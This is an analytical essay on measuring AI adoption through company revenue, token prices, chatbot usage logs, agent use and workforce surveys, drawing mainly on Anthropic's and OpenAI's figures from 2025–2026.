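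Egan and colleagues put Anthropic's consumer share at about 20%, but the prospectus suggests this is too high. Subscriptions brought in 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026, but that includes the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy. Customers who pay by usage supplied the other 80%. A few of them are probably individual developers, but hardly enough to offset the revenue from company plans.

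Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small group of customers. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September and supplied 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them switched suppliers, Anthropic's revenue could fall by several percent with almost no change in how much people use AI.

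### Run rate and recognized revenue

AI companies often announce revenue as an annualized run rate, which scales up sales from a short recent period to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. If usage-based sales were $2 billion in 28 days and subscriptions brought in $500 million a month, the run rate would be $26 billion plus $6 billion, or $32 billion. Recognized revenue is the amount that accounting rules let a company count for services it delivered in a given period. A company that had grown quickly to a $32 billion run rate might have recognized only half that amount over the past year.

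Comparing run rates with quarterly revenue shows how sales changed within the quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $40 billion, but it ended September at a run rate of about $50 billion. If its sales had grown steadily at 14% a month, which compounds to nearly 50% a quarter, September's would have annualized to about $45 billion, so OpenAI's growth probably picked up late in the quarter.

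Anthropic reported a run rate above $65 billion in July, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion. Unless July's figure used a more generous definition, Anthropic's sales barely rose between July and September, and most of its 47% growth had happened by the end of July. The definition is a concern because companies choose their own, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some annualize bookings instead of revenue.

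### The price of a token

Because businesses buy mostly by the token, their spending depends on token prices as much as on how much work they give the models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this market using prices and usage scraped from OpenRouter and records of each customer firm's daily token use on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and it handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

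Neither OpenRouter's data nor Azure's represents the whole economy. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent OpenRouter tokens and role-play for about 15%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps. Azure has more established customers but offered a limited set of models.

To compare prices at constant quality, the researchers used an index that combines eight benchmarks into one score. They found that the price of a token from a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by late 2025. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models.

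A customer's AI spending and token use can stay the same while the AI it buys improves. Suppose a law firm bought 100 million tokens a month from the best model of 2023 at $10 per million, and buys the same number from the best model of 2025 at the same price. Its monthly bill is $1,000 in both years, because it spends the money on better work instead of buying 2023 quality for $1.

Whether spending understates growth therefore depends on what one counts. While the average price per token is flat, spending grows as fast as the number of tokens, but much more slowly than the amount of work of a given quality that those tokens can do. The thirteenfold yearly price fall that Roodman and Bye estimate is a reason to expect the same gap. But multiplying all AI spending by such a figure would be a mistake, because buyers need different levels of quality. Someone who needs only 2023 quality saves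 99.9%, while someone who always needs the best model saves nothing. Demirer and colleagues find both kinds of buyer. Programmers use models close to the best available, while translation and role-play run mostly on much weaker ones.

Prices used to fall mainly through the release of new models. In weekly observations weighted by use, sellers changed prices 0.9% of the time for closed models, which only their creators and chosen partners can offer, and 10.5% of the time for open models, which anyone can download and host. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured quality, but their share of tokens never reached 30%.

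In 2026, companies selling closed models competed more directly on price. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. This adjustment is small because it accounts only for the price per token, not for improvements in the models.

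One model may need more tokens than another to finish the same task, so cost per task is a better unit than the token. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5 did. If so, a customer with a fixed list of tasks would pay 40% less, and Anthropic would need to sell 67% more tasks to earn the same revenue.

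### How buyers respond to lower prices

If token prices fall by half and buyers respond by using three times as many tokens, total spending rises. This is one form of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Demirer and colleagues tested for it using day-to-day price differences between companies that host the same model, and estimate an elasticity just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue.

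As with subscriptions, part of that response is switching, in this case between hosts of the same model. If all hosts cut their prices together, total use would rise by less than 12% and total spending would probably fall. The paper concludes that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate across the market in the short run. The estimate is preliminary, because sellers also set prices in response to demand, and the researchers could not fully remove that effect. It is also surprisingly low for identical models, well below the 4.6 for consumer subscriptions, perhaps because price gaps that last only a day or two may be too brief for developers to act on.

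Buyers could respond more strongly to lower prices in the long run, because cheaper tokens let developers build products that were too expensive before. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when the price of a given level of quality was falling fast. Revenue figures can't show whether that growth came from buyers responding much more strongly over a year than over a day, or from better models bringing in new demand on their own.

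Data from OpenRouter and Azure also show how far businesses lag behind the best models. When the tokens businesses bought are ranked by the quality of the model that produced them, even those at the 90th percentile came from models well below the best. The most used models also change quickly. The top ten on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and ten months earlier none of them existed. A dollar spent on tokens therefore buys output from different models from one year to the next.

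### Losses, circular sales, bundles and advertising

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The loss covers all of its operations, including research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI sells subscriptions below cost. Anthropic's prospectus gives a more telling ratio, revenue per dollar of computing, which rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra cautions that the computing in this ratio includes more than the work of answering customers, so the ratio is not a profit margin.

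Below-cost pricing is most likely when a heavy user has a flat monthly plan. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who used it spent about 20 times as much. Someone with usage as heavy as that top 5% on a flat $100 monthly plan would pay a small fraction of the metered price.

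Companies limit usage to contain costs, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it has changed its limits and may do so again. If it halved the limit on a $20 plan, subscribers who always use their full allowance would pay twice as much per task, but neither Anthropic's revenue nor the subscribers' card statements would show a price increase.

AI companies also buy from one another. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If a bank pays $100 for Claude through Amazon and Anthropic spends $60 of that on Amazon's servers, the two companies' AI sales add up to $160 or more, although the bank spent only $100. Industry totals that add up company revenues therefore count the same money more than once. GDP avoids this by counting only final goods.

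AI bundled with other products may never appear in anyone's AI revenue, even when people use it every day. Suppose a software company adds an assistant to its $12 office plan and raises the price to $14. The AI might account for $2 of the new price, more if customers would otherwise have left, or nothing if the company had planned the increase anyway.

Anthropic books the computing for free users under sales and marketing, so free use appears in its accounts only as a cost. The company has no plan to sell advertising. A company that did would also earn revenue from free users, equal to their number times the advertising income from each. At $0.50 per user a month, 900 million free users would bring in $450 million a month. Revenue would then follow the spread of use more closely, but it would be a worse guide to capability, because a better model that answered in one message instead of five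 would have fewer chances to show an advertisement.

### Whether revenue shows value

Many people take AI revenue seriously because buyers would not pay for something worthless. A single purchase shows the minimum the buyer expected to gain. A firm that pays $50,000 for a trial expects it to be worth at least that much, but may be wrong.

Repeat purchases are stronger evidence because the buyers have already used the product. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. The figure describes businesses, since it excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers. Few firms would increase their spending ninefold on a tool that had disappointed them. Usage-based billing strengthens the evidence, because firms aren't charged for accounts they have forgotten.

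Customers' payments for AI don't always match the economy's gains from it. Under metered billing, a firm whose agent needs three attempts at a task pays for all three. A start-up may buy tokens with investors' money and sell its product at a loss, in which case its spending reflects investors' hopes for the business. Some buyers' gains also come at other firms' expense. If two insurers each spend $1 million on AI-written advertising and win the same number of customers from each other, they sell no more insurance in total than before, even though each had good reason to spend the money.

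Revenue also misses consumer surplus, which may be the larger part of the value to individual users.

### Forecasting revenue, and forecasting with it

Anthropic's leaders underestimated how quickly its revenue would grow. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that the company's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. It did in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for that quarter, and the results were $11.6 billion and $974 million. It also told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and it reported more than $65 billion. These forecasts looked at most a year ahead, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to set targets it can beat.

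An outsider could have used a simpler method and assumed that revenue would grow at the same rate each quarter as in the previous one. The table tests this method on Anthropic, using quarterly figures from Fortune (2026), Anadolu Ajansı and 华尔街见闻. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus revenue for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth | Forecast from previous growth | Error |
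|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 75% | $1.65 billion | 19% too high |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 47% | $2.42 billion | 19% too high |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $3.00 billion | 37% too low |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $10.99 billion | 5% too low |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $28.2 billion | 66% too high |

The method gets the direction right every time, but this is an easy test because revenue has never fallen. It misses by more than a third in two of the five quarters, the two in which growth changed most. Growth slowed to 47% at the end of 2025 and then nearly tripled within three months, so the identical slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence that the market is saturated.

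In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames the latest slowdown mainly on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Business lost to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because growth in the two companies' combined revenue also slowed, from about 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. In dollars, the combined increase was slightly larger in the third quarter, at $8.7 billion against $7.9 billion in the second.

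Part of the reason may be limited supply. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have wanted more computing than it could provide. When demand exceeds supply, revenue depends on how quickly new data centers open, and a jump in sales may reflect a delivery of chips more than increased demand.

Anthropic's prospectus says that Claude has spread largely through developers and professionals who started using it on their own and then persuaded their employers to buy it. If so, consumer card spending should rise before business revenue. Consumer Edge's card data show spending on Claude rising sharply from around the end of 2025, and Anthropic's total revenue growth jumped from 47% to 132% in the next quarter. In quarterly data the two rose together, so card spending is at best a coincident indicator of revenue. The card data were still useful because Anthropic did not publish its accounts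 until the autumn of 2026.

That pattern can be misleading. In OpenAI's third quarter, business sales doubled while consumer sales rose by about a fifth, so a forecaster who tracked only consumer sales would have missed most of the growth.

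## Usage logs from chatbots and apps

Payment data leave out the roughly nine in ten chatbot users who pay nothing, and they don't show what anyone uses the product for. AI companies' own logs include free users and the content of messages. When someone sends ChatGPT a message, OpenAI stores the text along with the time, the account and its plan, the model that answered and the number of tokens it produced. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish statistics from their logs several times a year. Outsiders can download the totals but not the underlying messages, so they have to trust how the companies sample and categorize them.

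### Sorting messages that nobody reads

Chat logs don't record whether a message is about work. Reading a sample by hand would be slow and would intrude on users' privacy, so the companies use a language model to classify messages. A program gives the model each message in a random sample, along with definitions of the categories. The model returns a label, such as "work" or "not work", and the researchers see only totals.

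The best-known study of this kind is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, from September 2025. Its first author is the OpenAI chief economist who blames users for the gap between capability and use. The sample was 1.58 million messages from 1.1 million conversations, according to the news report *What ChatGPT Users Want*. It left out business and education accounts, people under 18, and anyone who uses ChatGPT without logging in, according to the United Nations University. A classifier labeled each message using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, since a message like "make it shorter" means little on its own. It had no information about the user, so a question about wine stains gets the same label whether it comes from a hotel cleaner or a dinner host.

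The accuracy of the labels is hard to establish. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the method, notes that the researchers tested their classifiers on only 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and that human raters often disagreed about how to label them. If a classifier matched people in 80% of 149 cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

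Constant error rates distort levels more than trends. Suppose 30% of messages are about work and the classifier mislabels 10% of both work and non-work messages. The measured share will be 34%. If the true share then falls to 20%, the measured share will fall to 26%, so a 10-point decline will look like 8 points. Trends become less reliable when the error rates change. Anthropic switched its classifier from one Claude model to another between August and November 2025, and the measured share of conversations that "automate" a task fell by four points over the same period. Anthropic thinks such switches have modest effects, but even a modest effect could explain a four-point fall.

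### What counts as a user

News reports most often quote the number of weekly active users, which comes from the same logs and needs no classifier. OpenAI counts an account as active if it sent at least one message in the past seven days. The table shows how this rule would count six made-up people.

| Who | Use in one week | Active accounts | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant with a personal and a work login | 5 messages on each | 2 | 10 |
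| A couple who share a login | 20 messages | 1 | 20 |
| A cook | One question about a recipe | 1 | 1 |
| A clerk | 40 emails drafted by the assistant in her email program | 0 | 0 |
| A programmer | Two jobs for an agent, each a day's work | 1 | 2 |
| **Total (six people)** | | **5** | **33** |

The total of five is nearly right, but only because the errors cancel out. The clerk is missing, and she represents a large group, because other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI reported that in spring 2026 developers were sending more than 15 billion tokens a minute through that channel. The programmer counts the same as the cook, despite getting more work out of AI than everyone else combined.

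Weekly users of ChatGPT rose from about 700 million in July 2025 to 900 million in late February 2026, a figure that CTV News cites. On July 28, The Information reported that the service was close to a billion, seven months after OpenAI had aimed to reach that number. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 29, gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. Growth of about 11% in the five months to July and 20% in the next two would be a sharp acceleration, but the September total may cover more products or more kinds of user than the earlier ones. The reported total has grown by about 70% since the middle of 2025.

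### What people ask ChatGPT for

By July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Non-work messages had risen from 53% of the total in mid-2024 to 73%. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over the year, while non-work messages grew eightfold.

Three topics made up nearly 80% of messages: practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan (28%), writing (28%), and looking up information (21%). Computer programming made up only 4%, which surprised the researchers, but many programmers had already moved to other products.

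The classifier also sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that about half were "asking", for information or advice. Another 40% were "doing", in which ChatGPT produced something the user could use, such as an email or code. The remaining 11% were "expressing", mostly play and personal reflection. "Doing" at work matters most for forecasting productivity, because a finished draft replaces labor more directly than advice does.

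OpenAI has continued the series in 2026 under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and still covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. Messages that make or analyze images and other media reached 7.8% of the total after a new image model came out in April 2026. This usage rose soon after the product improved, and that kind of response would make logs useful as an indicator of capability.

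The August release also says that the "adoption gap is closing" between countries. Part of its evidence is that countries in Latin America, Oceania and Africa rose in a ranking of messages per person. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) likewise finds the fastest relative growth in less developed countries. Neither finding is enough to show that the gap is closing. If use rises from 1% to 8% of adults in a poor country and from 10% to 40% in a rich one, it has grown eightfold in the poor country and fourfold in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 9 to 32 percentage points.

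### What households do with the time

The "non-work" category covers homework, job applications, tax forms and shopping as well as amusement. Logs end when the user closes the chat, so researchers need a record of users' other online activity to learn what they did next.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data from Comscore, a measurement company whose volunteers install software that tracks browsing on their home computers. The panel covers more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. The share of households that had opened ChatGPT at least once rose from 9.3% at the end of 2023 to 16.3% at the end of 2024. Gaps in use between richer and poorer households, and between younger and older ones, were growing.

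People may take up ChatGPT when their lives change, for example when they go back to college, so comparing adopters with everyone else would mislead. The researchers instead used a measure that predicted adoption but came before ChatGPT. They had a language model list five main activities for each of 160,000 websites and judge how many a chatbot could help with. Wikipedia scored five and Facebook zero. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five. Households with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by December 2024. The researchers then compared how browsing changed in more and less exposed households, and attributed the difference to the extra adopters.

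They found that adoption multiplied time on leisure sites by roughly 4.5 (about 150 log points) and left time on productive sites unchanged, even with ChatGPT counted as productive. In the half hour around a visit to ChatGPT, people were mostly on productive sites, and the sites they used less were ones a chatbot can replace, such as search and news. So households seem to use AI for chores and spend the time saved on entertainment.

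However, the researchers relied on a model to infer time savings from the increase in leisure browsing. Productive browsing did not shrink, so the extra leisure hours must have come from outside the home computer, perhaps from phones or television, which Comscore's data omit. They used rainy days, when people browse more, to estimate how extra time online normally divides between productive and leisure sites. Adopters' extra time went to leisure rather than dividing in the usual way. The researchers explain this with a model in which productive tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient, so that an hour's task would take 22 to 34 minutes.

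These estimates are probably too high. ChatGPT took up 0.4% of all browsing time at the end of 2024, or about 2.5% for the average household that had tried it. Such a small share seems unlikely to have more than quadrupled leisure browsing. The method also magnifies small errors, because dividing by 2.5 percentage points multiplies any difference between the two groups by 40. The most exposed sites include the homework tools Quizlet and Edgenuity, and in 2021 many pupils were still studying at home. Their households would have used such sites less as schools reopened, with or without ChatGPT. Controlling for age, income, region and the broad mix of sites helps, but a remaining difference of 1% would still add 40 log points. The direction of the result is believable, and the study is better evidence than any company's log of what happens after a chat ends. However, it predates most of the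 agents and stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

### Tasks, success and wages in Claude's logs

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the work tasks in the O\*NET catalogue. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) took one week in November 2025 and sampled a million chats and a million exchanges through its developer API. Claude classified them and estimated how long each task would take a person and whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic tested the classifiers on a small number of transcripts and calls them "directionally accurate", so comparisons between the figures deserve more trust than the figures themselves.

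The average chat concerned a task that would take a competent person 3.1 hours alone and took about 15 minutes with Claude. That would be a twelvefold gain if every chat had succeeded, but only 67% did. If the user has to do the whole job by hand after a failure, the expected time is 15 minutes plus a third of 3.1 hours, or about 76 minutes, and the gain is about 2.4-fold. Claude did worse on tasks that would take a person longer, so the real figure may be lower still. Developers' requests succeeded 49% of the time, though Anthropic could judge only single exchanges from them, some taken from the middle of a longer job.

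Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude chats in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Over the same period, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and the average US wage for the kind of work people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. Anthropic attributes the drop in the average wage mainly to new casual users asking about sports or the weather, and to programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code.

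The average value of tasks can fall even if existing users don't change how they use AI. If 100 people bring tasks worth $50 an hour and 20 newcomers bring tasks worth $38, the average falls to $48. Coursework also fell from 19% of chats to 12%, partly because some countries were on school holiday during the week that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling in the June edition and found that personal use is about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, and that questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May.

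Income accounts for much of the difference in usage between countries. A country with 1% higher GDP per person uses Claude about 0.7% more per person, and Denmark's use is about twice what its population would predict. The 20 countries with the heaviest use per person increased their share of the total from 45% to 48% by February, while ChatGPT was growing fastest in poorer countries. Claude's core users are programmers and other professionals, and ChatGPT has cheaper plans, so the two companies' logs may cover different stages of adoption. Coursework makes up more of Claude use in poor countries, and in some cases the use is more complex, because its few users there tend to be students and technical workers.

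### Do people get better with practice?

The March edition contains the most direct test so far of whether experience helps. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users in their conversations. The advantage fell to 3 points when Anthropic compared people who brought the same kind of task, and was 4 points after further controls for model, purpose and country.

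Anthropic warns that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the sample, and their absence alone could produce an effect of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up, and Claude succeeds 75% of the time for half of them and 65% for the other half, whose requests suit it less. The average is 70%. If 40 people from the second group then leave, the average among those who remain rises to 73.3%, even though nobody has learned anything.

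Following the same accounts over time avoids part of this problem. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks is cumulative, so someone who tries a kind of task only once still raises it. The number of messages is better evidence, but ChatGPT itself changed during those months.

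Comparing older and newer accounts gives a different result about the effect of experience than following the same users over time. On Claude, 38% of conversations from people who joined a year earlier are personal, against 44% from the newest users. On ChatGPT, individual users turned more towards personal use the longer they stayed, which accounted for more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages. The most likely reason for the difference is that Claude's early users were always more interested in work, so comparing them with newcomers reflects who joined first more than the effect of experience.

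### The sevenfold gap

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually write more for harder questions. OpenAI counts the tokens in these steps, called reasoning tokens, as a measure of depth. The sevenfold gap between power users and typical ones compares the monthly reasoning tokens of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan at the 95th percentile and at the median. Power users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. They also sent roughly 2.4 times as many messages, which accounts for most of the rest of the gap. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times the typical subscriber's total.

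The measure compares users with other users, so it does not show how much the models could do. The gap would still be sevenfold if every subscriber doubled their use, even though much less capability would go to waste, and it would close if the heaviest users lost interest. Almost any voluntary activity, from library loans to phone calls, has a small group of heavy users, so a ratio of seven does not show that the others are missing out.

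Comparing only Plus users is fair in that they all have the same tools, but it leaves out free users and those on the more expensive Pro plan. OpenAI thinks these omissions make its estimate conservative. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* also objects that OpenAI has no data on what people do with rival products and that its figures don't link reasoning tokens to productivity. The article also cites OpenAI's complaint that 19% of enterprise users have never used data analysis, though some of them may have no data to analyze.

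Later accounts have exaggerated the finding. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user, as Fortune (2026) reported. The original comparison was with the median, and in a typical skewed distribution (a lognormal one), someone who uses seven times the median uses only about 3.5 times the average. A later OpenAI text on capability overhang equates seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power, which the company sells. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presented the finding on the day OpenAI expanded the programme Osborne leads, which offers the company's services to governments. OpenAI gains if people believe that more tokens mean more prosperity, which is a reason to want the raw distribution published, but there is no sign that the arithmetic is wrong.

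The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on whether a report compares workers or firms. LeadDev summarizes an earlier OpenAI report on workers, while OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares firms.

| Comparison | Unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plus subscribers, 95th percentile and median | Reasoning tokens per month | 7 |
| Plus subscribers, 95th percentile and median | Reasoning tokens per message | Almost 3 |
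| Workers, 95th percentile and median | Messages | 6 |
| Workers, 95th percentile and median | Coding messages | 17 |
| Firms, top tenth and middle tenth, January 2026 | Output tokens per user | 2.6 |
| Firms, top tenth and middle tenth, June 2026 | Output tokens per user | 8.3 |

The gap in token use between firms tripled in five months. OpenAI describes the leading firms as pulling away, but it re-ranks firms each month by the same token counts it compares, so a firm that runs one huge job in June can enter the top tenth for that month. Some of the widening could come from different firms having bursts of use in different months. The larger cause is probably the arrival of agents, which work through many steps and produce far more text than a chat does. By June, Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens.

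### When one message is a day's work

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex with the same kind of automated classifier. Its six authors are all OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The paper divides users into three groups and measures, over 28 days, how many used Codex and how much of their combined ChatGPT and Codex output came from it.

| Group | Share of active users on Codex | Share of output tokens from Codex |
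|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Based on the first row, the average individual Codex user generated at least about 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT. Since the start of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold. The classifier estimated how long jobs would take a person, and the agent did not necessarily finish the jobs users submitted. More than a tenth of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

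Measures that worked for chat don't work for agents. Anthropic found that producing a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat or a session with its office agent Cowork, but only one prompt in its programming tool, Claude Code. Counting messages would therefore make Claude Code use look a thirteenth as large for the same article. Anthropic says in the June edition that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

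Token counts rise when an agent does more work, but also when it gets stuck. They still partly reflect value, since conversations that match the work of highly paid occupations use about twice as many tokens as those that match low-paid ones, though there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens.

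The arrival of agents also bears on the argument between Chatterji and Evans over whether users or products are to blame for the gap between capability and use. In the logs, use deepened most when new products arrived. People send 50% more messages as they gain experience with ChatGPT, while moving to Codex can multiply output twentyfold. When Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, users left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat. This supports Evans's view that products are to blame. It doesn't support the view that benchmarks overstate what the models can do, because a better product drew out ability they already had. Johnston and colleagues make a related point about organizations, where access to files, managers' expectations and someone to check the results seem to matter as much as the model does.

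### Breadth or depth

How deeply people use AI is better evidence of the spread of capability than how many people use it. A cook who asks for a recipe could have had a decent answer from the models of 2023, so a billion more users like her would not show whether people are using the new abilities of 2026 models. The 2023 models could not do a job that would take a person all day, so if the number of such jobs rises, people must be using new abilities, or at least trying to. The count of weekly users is still useful, since people who have never opened a chatbot are unlikely to start with an agent, but its growth will slow as it approaches the number of people with an internet connection, whatever happens to the models.

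Average depth is a poor measure because newcomers pull it down and a handful of heavy users push it up. A better measure would count the people who meet a fixed threshold, such as having AI complete at least one day-long task in the past month. Nobody publishes that number. The Codex figures give an upper estimate for one company. If under 1% of about a billion individual users opened the agent in June 2026, that was roughly 10 million people at most, and only some of them gave it a day-long task. This estimate leaves out employees on company accounts, rival agents such as Claude Code, and ChatGPT's own ability to use tools. ChatGPT Work, which offers agents to people who don't program, has probably raised the figure since.

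The same count would be most useful for economic forecasts among organizations, where 17.3% of users had already tried Codex. Logs cannot show how many hours those people worked or whether their employers sold more as a result.

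## Surveys of how many people use AI and for how long

Researchers have to ask people how much of their working week involves AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about this since 2024. Their results differ greatly from those of the polling company Gallup and the US Census Bureau, mostly because the surveys ask different groups different questions.

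### One question, asked every quarter

Bick, Blandin and Deming survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 in each wave, online through the commercial survey company Qualtrics. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* explains that Qualtrics draws on a panel of about 15 million members, which is not a random sample of the population. The economists therefore set targets for age, education, income and other traits, drop anyone who rushes through the questions, and weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of work.

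Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with examples such as ChatGPT, and say whether they have heard of it. Those who have not, about a quarter of respondents in 2024, skip the remaining AI questions and count as non-users. Everyone else with a job answers "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", a question modeled on one the government began asking about computers in 1984. A later question covers use outside work.

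| Share who use generative AI | Q3 2024 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose, ages 18–64 | 44.6% | 55.9% | 61.8% |
| For their job, employed people | 33.3% | 40.7% | 45.2% |
| For their job in the past week | 28.2% | 35.2% | 39.2% |

The first two rows come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. Adoption for any purpose has grown by about 10 percentage points a year, and that growth has not yet slowed.

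The share of adults who use generative AI is less certain than its growth over time. The economists first reported that 39.6% of adults used it in late 2024, but they raised that estimate to 45% after changing the order of the survey questions, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). The revision is as large as half a year's growth.

Single quarters are hard to interpret too. Each wave has roughly 3,500 employed respondents, so even with a perfectly random sample, chance could move the share who use AI for their job by about 2.3 percentage points between two waves. The average quarterly increase is 1.7 points, and the share fell by 2.3 points between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Forecasters can rely on the change over a year, but they would need several quarters of data to confirm a turning point.

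### Other panels and other wordings

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked almost the same question of a panel from a different company. They surveyed 25,146 respondents in all, over six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They found that 30.1% of workers used generative AI for their job in December 2024 and 38.3% in December 2025, both within about 2 percentage points of the Bick survey's figures.

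The two surveys show different trends for the second half of 2025. Hartley and colleagues found a plateau and then a slight decline, which they link to falling Google searches for ChatGPT and Gemini. The Bick survey recorded its fastest quarterly growth in work use at the end of that year. An earlier draft by Hartley's team put the March 2025 figure at 43.2%, compared with about 30% in the current version. The two surveys give similar levels at the end of each year, but neither is precise enough to show when adoption speeds up or slows down.

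Gallup asks workers how often they use AI in their job, and its headline number depends on which answers it combines. Of more than 22,000 workers surveyed in autumn 2025, 12% used AI daily, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By February 2026, half used it at least a few times a year and 28% used it frequently, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

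| Survey, late 2025 | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | At work, at least a few times a year | Nearly 50% of workers |
| Bick survey | "Do you use" it for your job, no period given | 41% of workers |
| Hartley and colleagues | The same question | 38% of workers |
| Bick survey | For the job, at least once last week | 35% of workers |
| Gallup | At work, at least a few times a week | About 25% of workers |
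| Gallup | At work, daily | 12% of workers |
| Bick survey | For the job, every workday last week | 12% of workers |

The surveys' results match when they use the same definition, as they do for daily use. Most of the remaining differences come from the reference period. A worker who uses AI one day every two weeks counts as a user in the top three rows and has an even chance of counting as one in the fourth.

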